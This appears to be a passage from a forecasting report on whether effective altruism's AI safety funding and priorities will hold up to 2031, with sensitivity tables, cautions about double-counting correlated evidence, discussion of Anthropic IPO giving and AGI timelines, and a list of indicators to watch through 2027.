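The forecast for Question A depends most on the chance that the work shrinks under pressure and the chance of a yes if AI stays first. The next table varies both and keeps the other three scenarios in the same proportions to one another.

| Chance that the work shrinks under pressure | Yes on A is 40% if AI stays first | Yes on A is 55% | Yes on A is 70% |
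|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 45% | 53% |
| 20% | 35% | 41% | 48% |
| 40% | 28% | 33% | 39% |

The forecast ranges from 28 to 53 percent and exceeds 50 percent only when both inputs are favorable. A forecaster who finds 41 percent too precise could say "somewhat less likely than not" and lose little information.

The forecast for Question B depends most on the split between AI and other causes. If the chance that EA turns to other causes doubled to 30 percent, at the expense of the scenario in which AI stays first, the forecast would fall from 59 to 48 percent. If that chance halved, the forecast would rise to 65 percent. The forecast would be 52 percent if the chance of a yes in the AI-first scenario were 65 percent instead of 80, and 65 percent if it were 90.

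### Counting one cause once

Suppose that in 2027 the press turns more hostile, several well-known staff leave EA organizations, and fewer students join. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each of these is twice as likely if EA's AI safety work is about to shrink under pressure as otherwise. A forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by eight, which raises the probability of that scenario from 20 percent to 67 percent. But if one new White House campaign caused all three, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and doubling the odds once gives 33 percent.

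There is a realistic danger of counting the same evidence twice, because the attacks on EA and the curiosity about it share a cause. The Khaleej Times account of the movement links both to the AI warnings that began in the summer. Those warnings can also affect staff departures and recruitment directly, without press coverage. Before updating on a second sign, a forecaster should ask whether it would have been surprising once the first had occurred.

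Favorable evidence can overlap in the same way. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports a TechCrunch estimate that combines about $80 billion in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in company matching. These three sources and the founders' $112 billion pledge all consist of Anthropic shares, so all four would shrink if the share price fell. Most of the money may not go to AI safety. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers.

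Government pressure could reduce giving from old and new donors at the same time. UA.News expects some employees to use donor-advised funds, and Simani found that two of the largest sponsors of these funds reserve the right to stop payments to a charity that is merely under investigation. They apply the policy unevenly, so an investigation wouldn't necessarily cut off an AI safety group. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that new donors would replace Coefficient Giving's grants under government pressure, which is when those grants are most likely to shrink.

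### If AI arrives early, or disappoints

Forecasts of advanced AI made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. In July, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median AGI dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who are forecasters with excellent track records. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

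Part of the gap comes from the institute's strict definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. A forecaster should probably favor the earlier dates but still give the later ones substantial weight.

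A very early arrival would change what Question A measures. If AI systems could do most safety research by 2029, a grant in 2031 might mainly buy computing time, and the same amount of money could produce far more work or work that no longer mattered. Donors might also have spent heavily in 2028 and 2029, while they thought it could still make a difference, and governments might have taken control of the most powerful systems. Either answer to Question A would then be weak evidence about whether EA had remained committed.

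If AI disappointed for a long time, the forecast question would still make sense, but the answer would more likely be no. Investors could lose confidence well before researchers do. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the Nasdaq index fell 2.3 percent on the day Anthropic listed, as doubts grew about whether AI investment would pay off. A crash would leave donors with less to give and make the danger from AI seem less urgent. But the head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off, so a disappointment would not necessarily end it.

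Dividing the forecast for Question A by the pace of AI shows how much depends on it. These weights and chances are judgments too.

| Path of AI by 2031 | Probability | Yes on A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most safety research by 2029 | 15% | 35% | 5% |
| Progress continues without that break | 65% | 46% | 30% |
| Long disappointment and falling AI shares | 20% | 30% | 6% |

This is the same 41 percent divided differently, so it is no reason to subtract more. Anyone who publishes the forecast should also give the 46 percent figure, because it applies if the question keeps its present meaning and AI investment hasn't collapsed.

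### What to watch through 2027

The updates below are in percentage points. The two for government action come from rerunning the scenario calculation, and the rest are judgments. If two indicators move for the same reason, only the larger update should count. When a publication date is uncertain, the table uses the expected date.

| When | Indicator | Update |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027, judging by the previous letter's date | Coefficient Giving's final AI total for 2026 | A: down 5 if it reaches $1.5 billion, because 2031 must then match a higher figure |
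| Spring 2027 | Many Anthropic employees become free to sell or give most of their shares | A: up 5 if new donors commit $200 million a year to AI safety through Coefficient Giving; down 3 if similar sums go through other funders |
| First half of 2027 | CEA's participation figures for 2026, and new pledges made away from its conferences | B: up 2 if both grow by a tenth; down 3 if both fall |
| By the end of 2027 | Results of a 2026 EA Survey | B: up 10 if AI gets 40 percent of top ratings or more; down 10 at 30 percent or less; no change within three points of 35 |
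| By the end of 2027 | A federal law that requires safety tests | A: 1 point at most, in either direction |
| December 2027 | Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for the year | A: up 5 if they match 2026; down 5 if they are less than half |
| Any time | A confirmed federal audit or subpoena of an EA grantmaker | A: down 7 |
| Any time | An executive order that names an EA grantmaker | A: down 14 |
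| Any time | Tuna and Moskovitz announce that they will stop funding AI safety | A: down 35 or more |
| Any time | A hostile speech, or one famous person leaving EA | None |
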